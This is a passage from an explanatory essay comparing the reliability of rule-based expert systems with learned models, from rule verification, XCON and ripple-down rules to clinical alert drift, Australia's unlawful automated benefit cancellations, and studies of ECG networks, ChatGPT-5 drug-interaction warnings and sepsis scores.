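The gap is easy to overlook because nearly new batteries seldom fail and whoever wrote the rules was thinking about old ones. Counting the combinations each rule covers would not reveal it either, because rule A covers six, B two, C one and D three, which adds up to 12, the total number of combinations.

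Rules A and B conflict for the driver with the broken alternator. An inference engine that stops at the first applicable rule will send this driver to a mechanic as long as rule A comes before rule B. If someone later sorts the rules by conclusion, the same engine may recommend a new battery instead, even though neither rule has changed. Adding the condition "the light stayed off" to rule B removes the conflict.

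ONCOCIN's checker assumed that every combination should have a rule, but some combinations can't occur, and the designers may want the system to abstain on others. A person therefore has to decide which reported gaps matter, and also whether conflicting rules are a fault. In MYCIN, it was acceptable for two rules to point to different organisms, because the program was weighing evidence for each.

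Loops run through several conclusions, so a table for one conclusion does not reveal them. If one rule infers a worn-out battery from a low charge and another infers a low charge from a worn-out battery, a simple backward-chaining engine trying to establish either fact will alternate between the rules forever. *Knowledge Base Verification* (Nguyen, Perkins and colleagues, 1987) describes a checker at the aerospace company Lockheed that traced dependencies between rules and reported such loops. It also reported conditions that no question or rule could satisfy, and values that were not permitted for a fact.

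### Too many combinations to list

A narrow scope makes a system much easier to test, because each yes-or-no input that the designers leave out halves the number of combinations to check. Someone can read through a table of 12 combinations in a minute. With 20 inputs there are 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million, and checking one per second would take 12 days nonstop. With 40 inputs there are about a trillion, which would take nearly 35,000 years at the same rate.

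Dividing the rules into separate groups helps even more. If 40 yes-or-no inputs fall into eight groups of five, and each group determines a different conclusion, there are 8 × 32 = 256 combinations to check. This works only when the groups are independent, which they may not be in medicine, where the same kidney test may affect the dose of a dozen drugs.

Modern checkers find overlaps and gaps in the rules without listing the combinations. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva, 2025) turns each check into a logical formula and gives it to a solver, a program that searches for values that would make the formula true. Two rules overlap if the solver finds a possible case that meets the conditions of both, and there is a gap if it finds one that meets the conditions of no rule.

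A solver could search the garage's rules for a gap as follows. The case must avoid rule A, so the light stayed off. With the light off, the case avoids rule D only if the headlights are dim. It must then avoid rule B, so the battery is no more than five years old, and rule C, so the battery is not between two and five. The battery must therefore be under two years old, and the solver has found the gap without examining the other 11 combinations. Such searches can take extremely long in the worst case, but they are often quick. A rule base of 600 rules, about the size of MYCIN's, has 179,700 pairs to compare, which a computer can manage.

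These definitions cover only possible cases, so Siala and colleagues let the user supply background facts, for example that nobody without a job has a salary above 50,000. The solver then ignores combinations that contradict those facts. If the user forgets such a fact, the checker will report faults in cases that never occur.

Siala and colleagues used these checks on rules that programs had learned from data. They counted how many pairs of rules with different predictions could apply to the same case. The average was about 50% of pairs with Orange, a widely used toolkit, and 99% with another, Boomer. Boomer deliberately combines many overlapping rules to reach an accurate answer, so its high figure is less of a concern. Redundancy was common in decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of questions. Of 196 classification trees from the toolkit scikit-learn, 175 contained at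 least one condition that could be dropped because other rules with the same outcome already covered the extra cases. In those trees, about a third of the conditions were redundant.

The figures weaken the common belief that a model made of rules must be easy to understand, though they don't measure how often hand-written rules overlap. If no rules conflict and no condition is redundant, a person can read the rule that applied as a complete and minimal reason for the answer. When rules overlap, that reading can be wrong. For example, a driver with dim headlights and a six-year-old battery satisfies rule B, but the recommendation also depends on the warning light.

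These checks can't show that the rules are right. If someone filled every gap in the garage's table with "new battery", the checker would report no faults. Robodebt would also have passed, because its averaging gave exactly one answer for every income record, with no gaps, conflicts or loops. But the answer was wrong for people with uneven earnings. To find such errors, someone has to compare the program's conclusions with the facts or the law.

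### XCON and the cost of constant change

Digital could check XCON's output every day, because staff soon discovered a wrong configuration when they tried to assemble the computer. But the right answers kept changing. Each new disk drive or cabinet brought new constraints on what would fit where, and engineers had to add these to the rules before customers could order the product.

XCON had fewer than 800 rules around 1980 and about 3,300 by the end of 1983. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, reported 6,200 rules and estimated that about half of them changed every year, which is about 12 rules per working day. Barker and O'Connor (1989), in *Expert Systems for Configuration at Digital*, counted about 17,500 rules across XCON and its related programs.

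The work never decreased, so Digital had to keep a permanent group of engineers on the rules, along with product specialists who could tell them what had changed. By the company's own account, the results justified the expense. Barker and O'Connor estimated that the whole family of programs saved tens of millions of dollars a year.

As XCON's rule base grew, each change became harder to make safely. Several rules often applied at once, and the inference engine gave priority to those that matched the most recent facts and those with more conditions, among other criteria. Engineers had learned to make one rule run before another by giving it an extra condition. Because nobody had written down the intended order, a newcomer could disrupt it by adding a correct rule.

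Digital therefore redesigned XCON using a method called RIME, short for "R1's implicit made explicit" (R1 was XCON's original name). Under RIME, each rule belonged to a named part of the configuration task and a named step within it. Some rules proposed actions, others eliminated unsuitable ones or chose among those that remained, and others carried out the chosen action. An engineer who learned a new fact about a cabinet could work out where to put the rule for it and which other rules it might affect.

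Soloway and colleagues argue that RIME would make maintenance easier, which is a reasonable expectation. But they wrote before Digital had years of experience with the new version, so their paper is better evidence that maintenance was difficult than that RIME made it easier. RIME also did not reduce the number of changes needed, because those came from the products.

### Correcting rules by adding exceptions

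Paul Compton, an Australian computer scientist, maintained a rule-based system that interpreted thyroid tests at the Garvan Institute in Sydney. The system was about 96% accurate when the laboratory began to use it. Raising that to 99.7% took years and roughly doubled the size of the rule base. Each correction meant editing rules that already worked for other patients, then rerunning old cases to see what the edit had broken.

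Compton and Jansen (1990), in *A Philosophical Basis for Knowledge Acquisition*, argue that this difficulty arises because experts are better at comparing cases than at stating general rules. An expert asked for a general rule gives one that is too broad, because they have a particular kind of patient in mind. The same expert can usually say at once why one patient needs a different report from another. In Compton's method, ripple-down rules, experts supply only these differences, and nobody ever edits an old rule.

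The garage could build its rules this way:

1. A mechanic looks at the first car, which has dim headlights, a six-year-old battery and a warning light that stayed off. He enters "new battery" and gives the dim headlights and the battery's age as his reasons. The program saves the rule together with the car's details.
2. A second car arrives with dim headlights and a seven-year-old battery, so the program recommends a new battery. The mechanic tests the car, finds a broken alternator and rejects the recommendation.
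3. The program compares the second car with the saved one and displays the differences, such as the warning light, which came on in the second car, and the mileage.
4. The mechanic picks the warning light. The program adds an exception beneath the first rule: if the light came on, replace the alternator instead.
5. The program checks that the first car still gets a new battery. It does, because its light stayed off. The program saves the second car with the new exception.
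6. A third car has the same symptoms as the second, but its alternator works and the belt that drives it has snapped. The mechanic adds an exception to the exception, and the program checks that the second car's answer has not changed.

The exception about the warning light applies only to cars that have already satisfied the first rule, so it can't change the advice on starter motors or fuel. An engineer adding a rule to XCON could not assume that its effects would be limited in this way. Later versions of the method can draw several conclusions about one case, so a new rule may apply to many saved cases. The expert then has to add conditions until the rule no longer applies to any saved case that should keep its old answer.

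Unlike an ordinary rule base, the method also shows when a question is missing. If the program had never asked about the warning light, the second car might have looked identical to the first. The mechanic would then have found no difference to choose, and the garage would have known to add a question.

However, the check in step 5 can miss bad rules. If the mechanic had picked the mileage, the program would have accepted a silly rule because the first car's answer would have stayed the same. Saved cases protect only against damage to similar cases. The expert may also have to enter the same knowledge several times, because an exception in one part of the structure doesn't correct the same mistake elsewhere. And the method depends on someone noticing that a conclusion is wrong.

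### Ripple-down rules in pathology laboratories

The method suited laboratories because pathologists were already reading the reports. PEIRS, a system at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney, added comments to chemical pathology reports to help doctors interpret the results. It went into routine use in 1991 with about 200 rules and grew to more than 2,000 over the next few years. Edwards, Compton and colleagues (1993) report that pathologists maintained the system themselves, without a knowledge engineer, and took about three minutes to add a rule. At that rate, adding 2,000 rules would take about 100 hours.

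About 95% of the comments were correct. At that rate, a pathologist whose laboratory issues 100 comments a day has five to correct, which takes only about fifteen minutes. This accuracy was acceptable only because someone read the reports before they went out, since five wrong comments a day would be a serious problem if they went straight to the wards.

Commercial successors to PEIRS are much larger. *Experience with Ripple-Down Rules* (Compton, Peters and colleagues, 2006) describes a laboratory that added over 16,000 rules in 29 months while its systems interpreted about six million cases, or roughly one new rule for every 375 cases. Each rule took a minute or two to add. The pathologists kept starting new rule bases, which suggests they didn't find the work a nuisance.

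These figures show that experts can maintain very large rule bases without engineers, but they are much weaker evidence of accuracy. A pathologist adds a rule after noticing a wrong or missing comment, so wrong comments that seem plausible are not counted. To measure the error rate, a laboratory would need a second pathologist to review a random sample of reports.

### Warnings about unfamiliar cases

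Once a system is nearly always right, reading every report becomes tedious and expensive, and people do it badly. *Knowledge Based Systems That Have Some Idea of Their Limits* (Compton, Preston and colleagues, 1996) proposes that the program flag the reports that most need reading, and calls this behavior prudence.

For each rule, the program records the cases in which the rule gave an accepted answer and the range of each measurement in those cases. When a measurement in a new case falls outside its range, the program still gives its conclusion but adds a warning. If the garage's battery rule has handled batteries between five and nine years old, a 14-year-old battery triggers a warning. If the mechanic agrees with the advice, the program widens the range to 14 and will not warn about that age again.

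This partly solves a problem that preconditions and exclusion rules leave open, because nobody has to foresee the unfamiliar case. The program still can't detect anything its questions don't cover, such as the fact that a car spent a night in a flooded river. A simple record of ranges also misses cases in which each value is ordinary but the combination is strange. In a hospital, five-year-olds and patients who weigh 90 kilograms are both ordinary, but a record of a five-year-old who weighs 90 kilograms probably contains a typing error.

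Flagging unusual cases produces many false warnings, since most are unusual in ways that don't affect the answer. Suppose a program gets 20 of a laboratory's 1,000 reports wrong, and issues 150 warnings that include 18 of the 20 errors. Then 132 of the warnings, or 88%, are false. That rate would make them useless as alerts to a busy doctor, but they would still help a pathologist who would otherwise have to read all 1,000 reports, because reading 150 would find 18 of the 20 errors. The 850 reports without a warning contain two errors, or one in 425.

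Whether that is good enough depends on what the two errors are. In Compton's early tests, the warnings caught most errors but not all. The tests used another program in place of a human expert so that the researchers could run many thousands of cases. A laboratory that releases unflagged reports without review should still read a random sample of them to find errors that the warnings miss.

### Alerts that stop working

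Prudence warnings respond to unfamiliar cases. Rules can also fail on familiar cases because of drift, which occurs when the world or the data changes and a system that used to be right becomes wrong.

Amiodarone, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms, can damage the thyroid gland, so Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston had an alert that reminded doctors to test the thyroid of patients who had taken it for a long time. The rule identified the drug by an internal code number. In 2009 the hospital changed the code in another part of its software, and nobody updated the rule. Patients with the old code on their records still triggered the alert, but those with new prescriptions did not, so the number of reminders fell gradually. More than three years passed before an employee demonstrating the system noticed that an expected alert had not appeared.

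Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), who tell this story in *Analysis of Clinical Decision Support System Malfunctions*, investigated three other failures at the same hospital:

| Alert | What went wrong | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Thyroid tests for patients on amiodarone | Another system changed the drug's code | The alert gradually stopped |
| Lead screening for young children | Someone edited the rule by accident | The alert stopped |
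| Numerous alerts | An upgrade of the record software | Alerts appeared for the wrong patients |
| Aspirin and similar drugs | An outside service that classifies drugs failed | The alert recommended a drug to patients already taking one |

Only the lead-screening failure involved a change to the rule itself. In the other three, rereading the rule would have shown no change. Checking for gaps and conflicts would not have helped with the amiodarone alert either, but comparing the codes in the rules with the current drug list every night might have caught the problem.

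Malfunctions like this hospital's are common. Wright and colleagues surveyed chief medical information officers, the doctors in charge of hospitals' clinical software, and 93% of those who replied had experienced at least one. Two-thirds said malfunctions happened at least once a year. The survey had only about 30 replies, and people who had seen a malfunction may have been more likely to answer, but even rates half as high would be worrying.

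*Clinical Decision Support Alert Malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018), a later study, collected 68 malfunctions from several organisations. The most frequent causes were mistakes in building the alert, mistakes in the idea behind it, and new codes or terms that the rule did not include. Most of the malfunctions were discovered because a user complained. This probably biases the collection towards alerts that appear when they shouldn't, because a doctor who keeps seeing a senseless alert will eventually report it, while very few doctors notice when an alert fails to appear.

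Counting how often each alert fires is an easy way to find the silent failures. On a graph, the fall in the amiodarone alerts was obvious in hindsight. An automatic monitor, though, needs to compare counts over a long enough period. If an alert declines by 1% a week, the change from one week to the next will be lost in noise. After a year the alert is firing about 41% less often, so a comparison with the same week a year earlier would reveal the problem.

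### When the law changed and the program did not

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework had a similar fault, though in this case an Act of Parliament had changed. Since 2018, the framework has penalised people on unemployment benefits who miss appointments or fail to apply for enough jobs. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) explains that a person who collects five demerits, and whom officials judge capable of meeting the requirements, enters a "penalty zone". The first failure there costs one week's payment and the second costs two. The third cancels the payment, so the person loses four weeks' money and has to apply again. At 2025 rates, four weeks of the main benefit was about A$1,430 to A$1,670 for most people, who were already living below the poverty line.

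The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the policy, and Services Australia, which runs Centrelink, makes the decisions about penalties. After a third failure, an officer at Services Australia considered whether the person had a reasonable excuse. If the officer found none, they recorded the failure and the computer immediately cancelled the payment.

Until April 2022 this matched the law, which said the payment "must" be cancelled if there was no reasonable excuse. Once the officer had decided whether there was a reasonable excuse, there was nothing left to decide, and a program could safely do the rest. An amending Act then replaced "must" with "may", so the officer also had to decide whether cancellation was appropriate. For example, someone might have missed a morning appointment without a reasonable excuse but turned up the same afternoon. In Germany,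 a change like this would have meant that an authority could no longer automate the decision under section 35a.

The agencies did not change the program or their procedures. The program still cancelled payments as soon as an officer recorded a failure, and the officers did not consider the new question.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | Services Australia asks DEWR what removing "must" will mean. DEWR replies that it intends no change to existing processes |
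| 8 April 2022 | The new law takes effect |
| September 2023 | Outside lawyers advising DEWR on another matter raise the problem |
| March 2024 | DEWR receives draft legal advice |
| 4 July 2024 | DEWR pauses these cancellations |
| 27 November 2024 | DEWR officials brief the Ombudsman's office |

The fault went unnoticed for about 17 months, and DEWR then took almost ten more to stop the cancellations. In that time 964 people lost their payments. (IDM's *Automated Decisions Breached Law for Thousands* gives a number ten times as large, apparently because a footnote mark ran into the figure.) After the pause, another 45 people wrongly received automated cancellations under a different section. The 964 cancellations were unlawful because nobody had exercised the discretion. An officer who considered the cases properly might still have cancelled some of the payments, so the figure does not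 show how many people deserved to keep them.

#### Why the checks missed it

DEWR believed that the amendment only described what its staff already did. Its policy team assumed that the lawyers knew how the automation worked, while the lawyers assumed that the policy team understood what the new wording implied. Services Australia came closest to finding the fault. It asked for more detail about the removal of the word "must" and described a meeting as "critically important", but raised no further concerns afterwards.

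The Commonwealth Ombudsman explains why both agencies' quality checks were of little use. DEWR tested whether the software followed its business rules, the department's statement of what the program should do. Since nobody had changed the business rules, the software passed. Services Australia reviewed whether the legislation supported individual decisions, but its staff assumed the automatic step was lawful.

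A single test case, in which a person had no reasonable excuse but attended later the same day, could have revealed the problem. An officer should decide such a case, but the program would have cancelled the payment. However, people write such a test only if they have realised that the law has changed, and DEWR had missed this. A more dependable safeguard is a register that links each rule in the program to the clause of the law behind it. When Parliament amends a clause, somebody then has to check every rule in the register and sign a statement that it is still correct, even if everyone expects it to be.

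According to DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to the independent assurance review* (2025), the consulting firm Deloitte later reviewed whether the rules coded into the department's system could be traced back to law and policy. Deloitte concluded that it could give no assurance about the system's decisions. The software had become increasingly unstable, and some of the harm to job seekers came from successive changes that had unexpected effects.

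#### Repairs that caused new errors

Separately from the legal fault, DEWR found five programming errors in the system. The first two kept people in the penalty zone too long and affected 1,165 job seekers. DEWR's technical staff identified the first in April 2020, but the department did not release a fix for the two errors until August and September 2023. That fix caused the third error. When officials removed a demerit from someone's record, the program did not release them from the penalty zone. It wrongly applied 99 penalties to 73 people before DEWR corrected the error in April 2024.

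Ripple-down rules guard against this kind of damage by checking each correction against saved cases. DEWR could have done the same with ordinary software by keeping a file of past situations with their correct outcomes, including one where removing a demerit should release a person from the zone, and running them all before each new version went live. The file would not have caught the change from "must" to "may", because stored answers may be out of date after an amendment, and a program could then match all of them while still applying the old law.

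#### Restarting the cancellations

The 2022 Act also required DEWR's secretary to issue a Digital Protections Framework, a set of safeguards for people who deal with employment services online. More than three years later, the department still had not issued one. After the Robodebt royal commission, it had put its draft aside to wait for rules covering the whole government. The Ombudsman thought it would have been much better to issue the draft and revise it later if necessary.

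Simon Duggan, who now heads the department, announced in August that a new draft would soon go out for consultation (Duggan, 2026, *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*). He also promised human involvement in key decisions and a compensation scheme. He expected the cancellations at the centre of the Ombudsman's report to resume in the first quarter of 2027.

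Other parts of the framework have already restarted. DEWR's *Assuring the integrity of the Targeted Compliance Framework* confirms that on 26 October 2026 the department resumed cancelling the payments of people who do not re-establish contact with employment services within four weeks. In *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*, the Antipoverty Centre (2026) and several other groups objected that the department had not shown how its new processes would prevent unlawful decisions. They said there were more than 80,000 cancellations under these rules in a single year before the pause. At that rate, a fault affecting 1% of cancellations would affect about 800 people in a year, nearly as many as the earlier fault affected in 27 months.

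## Reliability compared with learned systems

"Reliable" can describe several properties, so anyone comparing rule-based and learned systems has to measure each one separately. For example, the program that cancelled payments under Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework was perfectly consistent, but all 964 cancellations were unlawful.

| Part of reliability | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Error rate within the scope | Run the system on a representative sample of the cases it is meant to handle, and compare its answers with an independent standard |
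| Behaviour outside the scope | Run it on other cases, and count how often it abstains and how often it gives a wrong answer |
| Repeatability | Enter the same case several times, and count how often the answer changes |
| Predictability of failures | Ask people which cases the system will get wrong, then run those cases |

The garage's four car rules always give the same answer for the same input, and a mechanic who reads them can predict that they will fail on broken alternators. But they give bad results outside their scope, such as recommending a new battery for a tractor.

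### Electrocardiograms and blocked arteries

*The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* gives an example of a written rule in an electrocardiogram program. If the PR interval, the time a signal takes to pass from the heart's upper chambers to the lower ones, exceeds 200 milliseconds, the program diagnoses first-degree heart block. A neural network instead develops its own criteria from thousands of recordings.

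The most urgent use is finding heart attacks in which a coronary artery is completely or almost completely blocked, because opening the artery quickly saves heart muscle. Doctors usually rely on the STEMI criteria, a written rule that requires a raised segment of the tracing in at least two neighbouring leads. Many blocked arteries don't raise that segment enough to meet the criteria.

*Improved Detection of Acute Coronary Occlusion Myocardial Infarction by an Artificial Intelligence* (Lindow, Nyström and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on 24,511 patients who came to five Swedish emergency departments with chest pain in 2017 and 2018. Before running any of the programs, the researchers used X-ray images of the arteries, blood tests and expert review to establish that 467 patients had a blocked artery. They then ran Queen of Hearts, a neural network made by Powerful Medical,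 and the rule-based Glasgow program. They also had a computer apply the STEMI criteria and an extended version of them. I calculated the approximate counts in this table from the published percentages.

| Method | Blocked arteries detected (of 467) | False alarms (among 24,044 other patients) | Share of alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen of Hearts (network) | 243 (52%) | 237 | 51% |
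| Glasgow program (rules) | about 150 (32%) | about 425 | 26% |
| STEMI criteria (rules) | 107 (23%) | 504 | 17% |
| Extended criteria (rules) | about 190 (41%) | about 1,200 | 14% |

The network missed fewer blocked arteries than any of the rules and raised fewer false alarms. It detected 100 of the 107 that the STEMI criteria detected, plus 143 others. A hospital that used both would find seven more blocked arteries than with the network alone, but would also get 455 more false alarms.

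A single error rate would have hidden all this. The network was wrong about 461 patients (1.9%), while a program that always answered "no blocked artery" would be wrong about 467 (also 1.9%). When a condition is rare, the error rate has to be split into missed cases and false alarms.

The comparison put the rules at some disadvantage. Ambulance crews took patients with an obvious STEMI straight to a specialist unit, so the study lacked many of the cases the criteria detect best. The Glasgow program was not designed specifically to find blocked arteries. The STEMI criteria are also not meant for patients with pacemakers or certain other heart conditions. When Lindow and colleagues left those patients out, the criteria detected 26% of blocked arteries and the network 55%, so including them explains little of the gap.

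Three of the paper's authors hold shares in Powerful Medical. The company ran its software without knowing the diagnoses, which is a good safeguard, but a test by people with no stake in the product would be more convincing. The study was also retrospective, so it can't show whether patients would have received treatment sooner or lived longer.

Queen of Hearts had done better in an earlier test, where it detected 66% of blocked arteries and raised false alarms in 2.3% of the other cases. In Sweden, with a threshold that gave nearly the same false-alarm rate (2.4%), it detected 61%. Its ability to tell the two groups apart had declined only slightly, but its alarms were much less reliable because blocked arteries were rarer in Sweden. *From Electrocardiography to the Catheterization Laboratory* reports that 21.6% of the cases in the earlier test had a blocked artery, compared with 1.9% in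 Sweden. At those rates, about 89% of the alarms in the earlier test would have been right, against 33% in Sweden. A hospital that knew only the earlier results would greatly overestimate the chance that an alarm was right.

### Comparisons that favour one side

A comparison can also mislead when the two systems use different thresholds for raising an alarm. *Deep learning-based analysis of 12-lead electrocardiograms in school-age children* (Toba, Mitani and colleagues, 2025) tested a neural network and a rule-based program on 310 ECGs from a Japanese hospital, 84 of them abnormal.

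| System | Abnormal ECGs missed (of 84) | False alarms (of 226) |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program | 4 | 128 |
| Network at its usual threshold | 18 | 36 |
| Network adjusted to miss as few as the rules | 4 | about 142 |

At its usual threshold, the network was right about 83% of the ECGs and the rules about 57%, but the network missed more than four times as many abnormal ECGs as the rules did. When Toba and colleagues adjusted the network's threshold so that both systems missed four, there was no significant difference in false alarms. The network did better on several individual abnormalities, but two of those each appeared in only one test ECG.

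The network had an advantage because it had learned from ECGs recorded at the same hospital, in the same years and on the same kind of machine as the test ECGs, though from different children. The three cardiologists who decided the correct readings could see the rule-based program's output, which may have swayed them in its favour.

Cardiologists' readings are the most common standard in this field. *Artificial intelligence for electrocardiographic diagnosis of perioperative myocardial ischaemia*, a review of 177 studies, found that 171 used them and four used X-ray images of the arteries. A network that matched the cardiologists' readings, mistakes included, would get a perfect score in most of these studies.

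The choice of cases can also decide the result. Karim, Helseth and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Detection of Occlusive Myocardial Infarction from Electrocardiograms Interpreted as "Normal"*, studied 42 patients with blocked arteries. Each had at least one ECG that a rule-based program had called normal but on which an expert had recognised the heart attack. Queen of Hearts detected 34 of the 42 (81%) on the first ECG. This proves that rule-based programs can miss heart attacks that a network detects, which matters because some doctors have proposed that "normal" ECGs need no immediate review. But it can't show how often that happens, since the study included only patients whose heart attacks the rules had missed. It also included no patients without a blocked artery, so it couldn't measure false alarms.

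Rules also look worse when a study includes cases they can't answer. *Accessory pathway analysis using a multimodal deep learning model* (2021) compared a network with a written decision tree at locating extra electrical connections in the heart. The network was 78% accurate and the decision tree 61%. The paper sorts patients into four groups but gives the decision tree no score for one of them, and the network recognised 97% of that group. The network still did better on two of the other three groups, but the overall figures exaggerate its advantage.

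### Drug interactions: a checker against ChatGPT-5

A drug-interaction checker looks up the drugs on a patient's list in a database that specialists have compiled. It can therefore find only the interactions they have entered. A large language model takes the list as text and generates an answer from patterns in its training data, so it can produce a warning about any pair of drugs.

Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions*, tested both on the medication lists of 101 intensive-care patients in Türkiye. They instructed ChatGPT-5 to report only interactions that call for changing the treatment or that rule out the combination entirely. It produced 726 warnings, about seven per patient. The UpToDate checker rated the same pairs of drugs as follows:

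| UpToDate's rating | ChatGPT-5 warnings |
|---|---|
| No known interaction | 349 (48%) |
| No action needed | 35 (5%) |
| Monitor the patient | 262 (36%) |
| Consider changing the treatment | 59 (8%) |
| Avoid the combination | 21 (3%) |

By UpToDate's standard, only 80 of ChatGPT-5's 726 warnings (11%) were serious enough to report. Doctors who already override most alerts would probably not read such a list carefully. ChatGPT-5 also missed 25 of the 84 interactions (30%) for which UpToDate's checker advised considering a change.

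Ceylan and colleagues stress that ChatGPT-5 rated 92.6% of the "no interaction" pairs as major, but the instructions allowed only the two most serious ratings for any pair it listed. That percentage is therefore poor evidence that ChatGPT-5 exaggerates severity, though the number of needless warnings is still a problem. A more important limitation is that UpToDate was both the standard and the competitor, so any disagreement counted against ChatGPT-5, even if the database was wrong. Interaction databases also differ in what they cover and how they grade severity. The study shows that ChatGPT-5 can't replace this checker, but it doesn't measure the checker's own error rate.

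*Comparing Artificial Intelligence (ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek) and Oral Surgeons* (Tayeb, Barausse and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern using a different standard, the consensus of experienced surgeons on 500 constructed dental cases. ChatGPT-5 detected 98.0% of the interactions that needed action, but correctly cleared only 56.7% of the cases that did not. At those rates, if 100 of every 1,000 patients had an interaction that needed action, it would correctly warn about 98 of them and falsely warn about roughly 390 of the other 900. These figures don't show whether a rule-based checker would have done better on the same cases.

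### The same question asked twice

A checker gives the same answer to the same list until somebody updates its database. A language model usually generates each word partly at random, so its answer can change between attempts. Ceylan and colleagues cite a study by Bischof and colleagues in which ChatGPT gave inconsistent answers to 90% of repeated prompts. That study did not clearly identify the version of ChatGPT, so the figure may not apply to newer models.

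Developers can reduce this variation by setting the "temperature", which controls randomness, to zero. Ceylan and colleagues did so, but they don't report asking about the same patient twice. They also couldn't check whether OpenAI had revised the model during the two weeks of testing. A hospital that needs repeatable answers would have to control the exact model version as well as its settings.

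Learned systems in general don't have this problem. A frozen ECG network on a hospital's own computer will ordinarily give the same output for the same recording, just as the Glasgow program does. Gárate and colleagues chose fixed rules for their antibiotic adviser partly because rules give repeatable results. That advantage is therefore much greater over language models than over ordinary networks.

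Repeatability also doesn't make an answer stable when the input changes slightly. A rule-based ECG program with a PR interval threshold of 200 milliseconds changes its diagnosis if the interval is 199 in one recording and 201 in the next, even though the patient's heart may be no different. A network with a fixed threshold has the same weakness. In the Swedish study, Queen of Hearts gave one man with a blocked artery a score of 0.49, below its threshold of 0.5, so it missed a heart attack that the STEMI criteria detected.

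### Sepsis criteria and learned sepsis scores

Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, can kill within hours. Many hospitals therefore use software to look for early signs in patients' records. A traditional rule, the SIRS criteria, raises a warning when a patient has at least two of four signs: an abnormal temperature, a fast pulse, fast breathing and an abnormal white blood cell count.

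The rule is easy to check by hand, but 2015 research found serious problems with it. In one large American study, almost half of patients on ordinary wards met at least two of the criteria at some point, far more than could have had sepsis. In Australian and New Zealand intensive-care units, the rule missed about one in eight patients who had an infection and a failing organ.

The best-known learned alternative is the Epic Sepsis Model, a regression model that the American medical-records company Epic fitted to hospital records. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases. It raised alerts in 18% of all stays, and only about 12% of those alerts were correct.

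The researchers also calculated the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without it. Random scores would give 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. Performance can fall this much when a model moves to a hospital with different patients or when outside researchers define sepsis differently from the developer.

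The miss rates for SIRS (one in eight) and the model (two in three) are not directly comparable, because they come from different patients and different definitions of sepsis. SIRS also warns about far more people. A fair comparison would run both on the same patients and allow each the same number of alerts.

A 2024 study at Yale's hospitals compared learned scores with a hand-written one for predicting which patients would soon die or need intensive care. On more than 360,000 hospital stays, a learned score called eCART had an AUC of about 0.90, clearly better than the 0.83 of the National Early Warning Score, a table of points that doctors can add up by hand. Epic's Deterioration Index, which is also learned, did slightly worse than the table, at 0.81.

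In a later Michigan study, published in 2024, the Epic Sepsis Model's AUC was about 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and close to chance for predictions made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. Much of the model's apparent skill may therefore have come from data that existed because a doctor already suspected an infection. A score that mostly reflects the doctor's suspicion looks accurate in a retrospective test but is of little use as a warning.

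Epic released a revised version in 2022 and recommended that hospitals train it on their own records. The Michigan results don't apply to that version, and each locally trained model needs its own test. Some learned scores stay accurate at other hospitals. Sepsis Watch, a neural network developed at Duke University's hospital, had an AUC above 0.9 when researchers tested it in 2025 at emergency departments in another health system. That result is encouraging, but AUCs from hospital systems with different patients can't be used to rank the models.

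### How learned systems abstain

A learned system can abstain, but it usually does so when a number crosses a limit rather than when a case meets a written condition. The simplest method is a confidence threshold. Developers test the finished system on labelled cases kept out of training, choose the lowest confidence at which its errors stay acceptably rare, and refer every case below it to a person. As with rules, the benefit depends on how many cases the system still answers and how well people decide the rest.

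The figures that Lindow and colleagues published for different thresholds allow a rough test of this method. Suppose a hospital acted on every Queen of Hearts score above 0.5, ignored scores of 0.05 or less, and sent the patients in between to a cardiologist:

| Score | Patients | Patients with a blocked artery |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | 480 | 243 (51%) |
| Between 0.05 and 0.5 | 638 | 57 (9%) |
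| 0.05 or less | 23,393 | 167 (0.7%) |

The middle group would be worth a cardiologist's time, since one in eleven of these patients has a blocked artery. But a low score doesn't guarantee that a patient has no blockage. Of the 224 blocked arteries that the network missed at its usual threshold, 167 had scores of 0.05 or less, so a cardiologist would never review about three-quarters of the misses. In some of these patients, the first ECG may have shown no sign of the blockage, in which case no one could have found it from that ECG.

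A network's confidence is even less reliable on unfamiliar cases. A network that sorts car faults into "battery" and "starter motor" has to split 100% probability between the two. If someone enters data about a tractor, the network may well put 97% on "battery", because its training didn't include "neither" as an answer.

Developers therefore add a separate check for unfamiliar inputs. One common method measures how far a new case lies from the training cases, using the network's internal numbers, which are similar for similar cases. The program abstains if the distance is greater than for, say, 99% of the training cases. This resembles Compton's prudence warnings, but it can also detect unusual combinations of ordinary values.

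The check can fail when the network's measure of similarity leaves out what matters. In a 2019 experiment, Eric Nalisnick and colleagues trained models to estimate how typical an image was of their training data, small photographs of animals and vehicles. The models rated pictures of house numbers as more typical than the training photographs themselves. Methods have improved since, but the experiment shows why developers have to test such a check on unfamiliar cases rather than assume it works.

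Both methods also depend on the data staying much the same. Suppose the garage sets a threshold at which its network answers 700 of 1,000 past cases and gets 2% of those 700 wrong. Then a new car model arrives with headlights that stay bright when the battery is flat. The network may remain just as confident about these cars while getting a quarter of them wrong. In 2019, Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues tested this kind of change by distorting images in steps. The networks became less accurate with each increase in distortion, but their confidence did not fall enough to match. Averaging several separately trained networks helped but didn't solve the problem. Some newer methods mathematically guarantee an error rate, but the standard guarantee holds only if new cases resemble the ones used to set the threshold.

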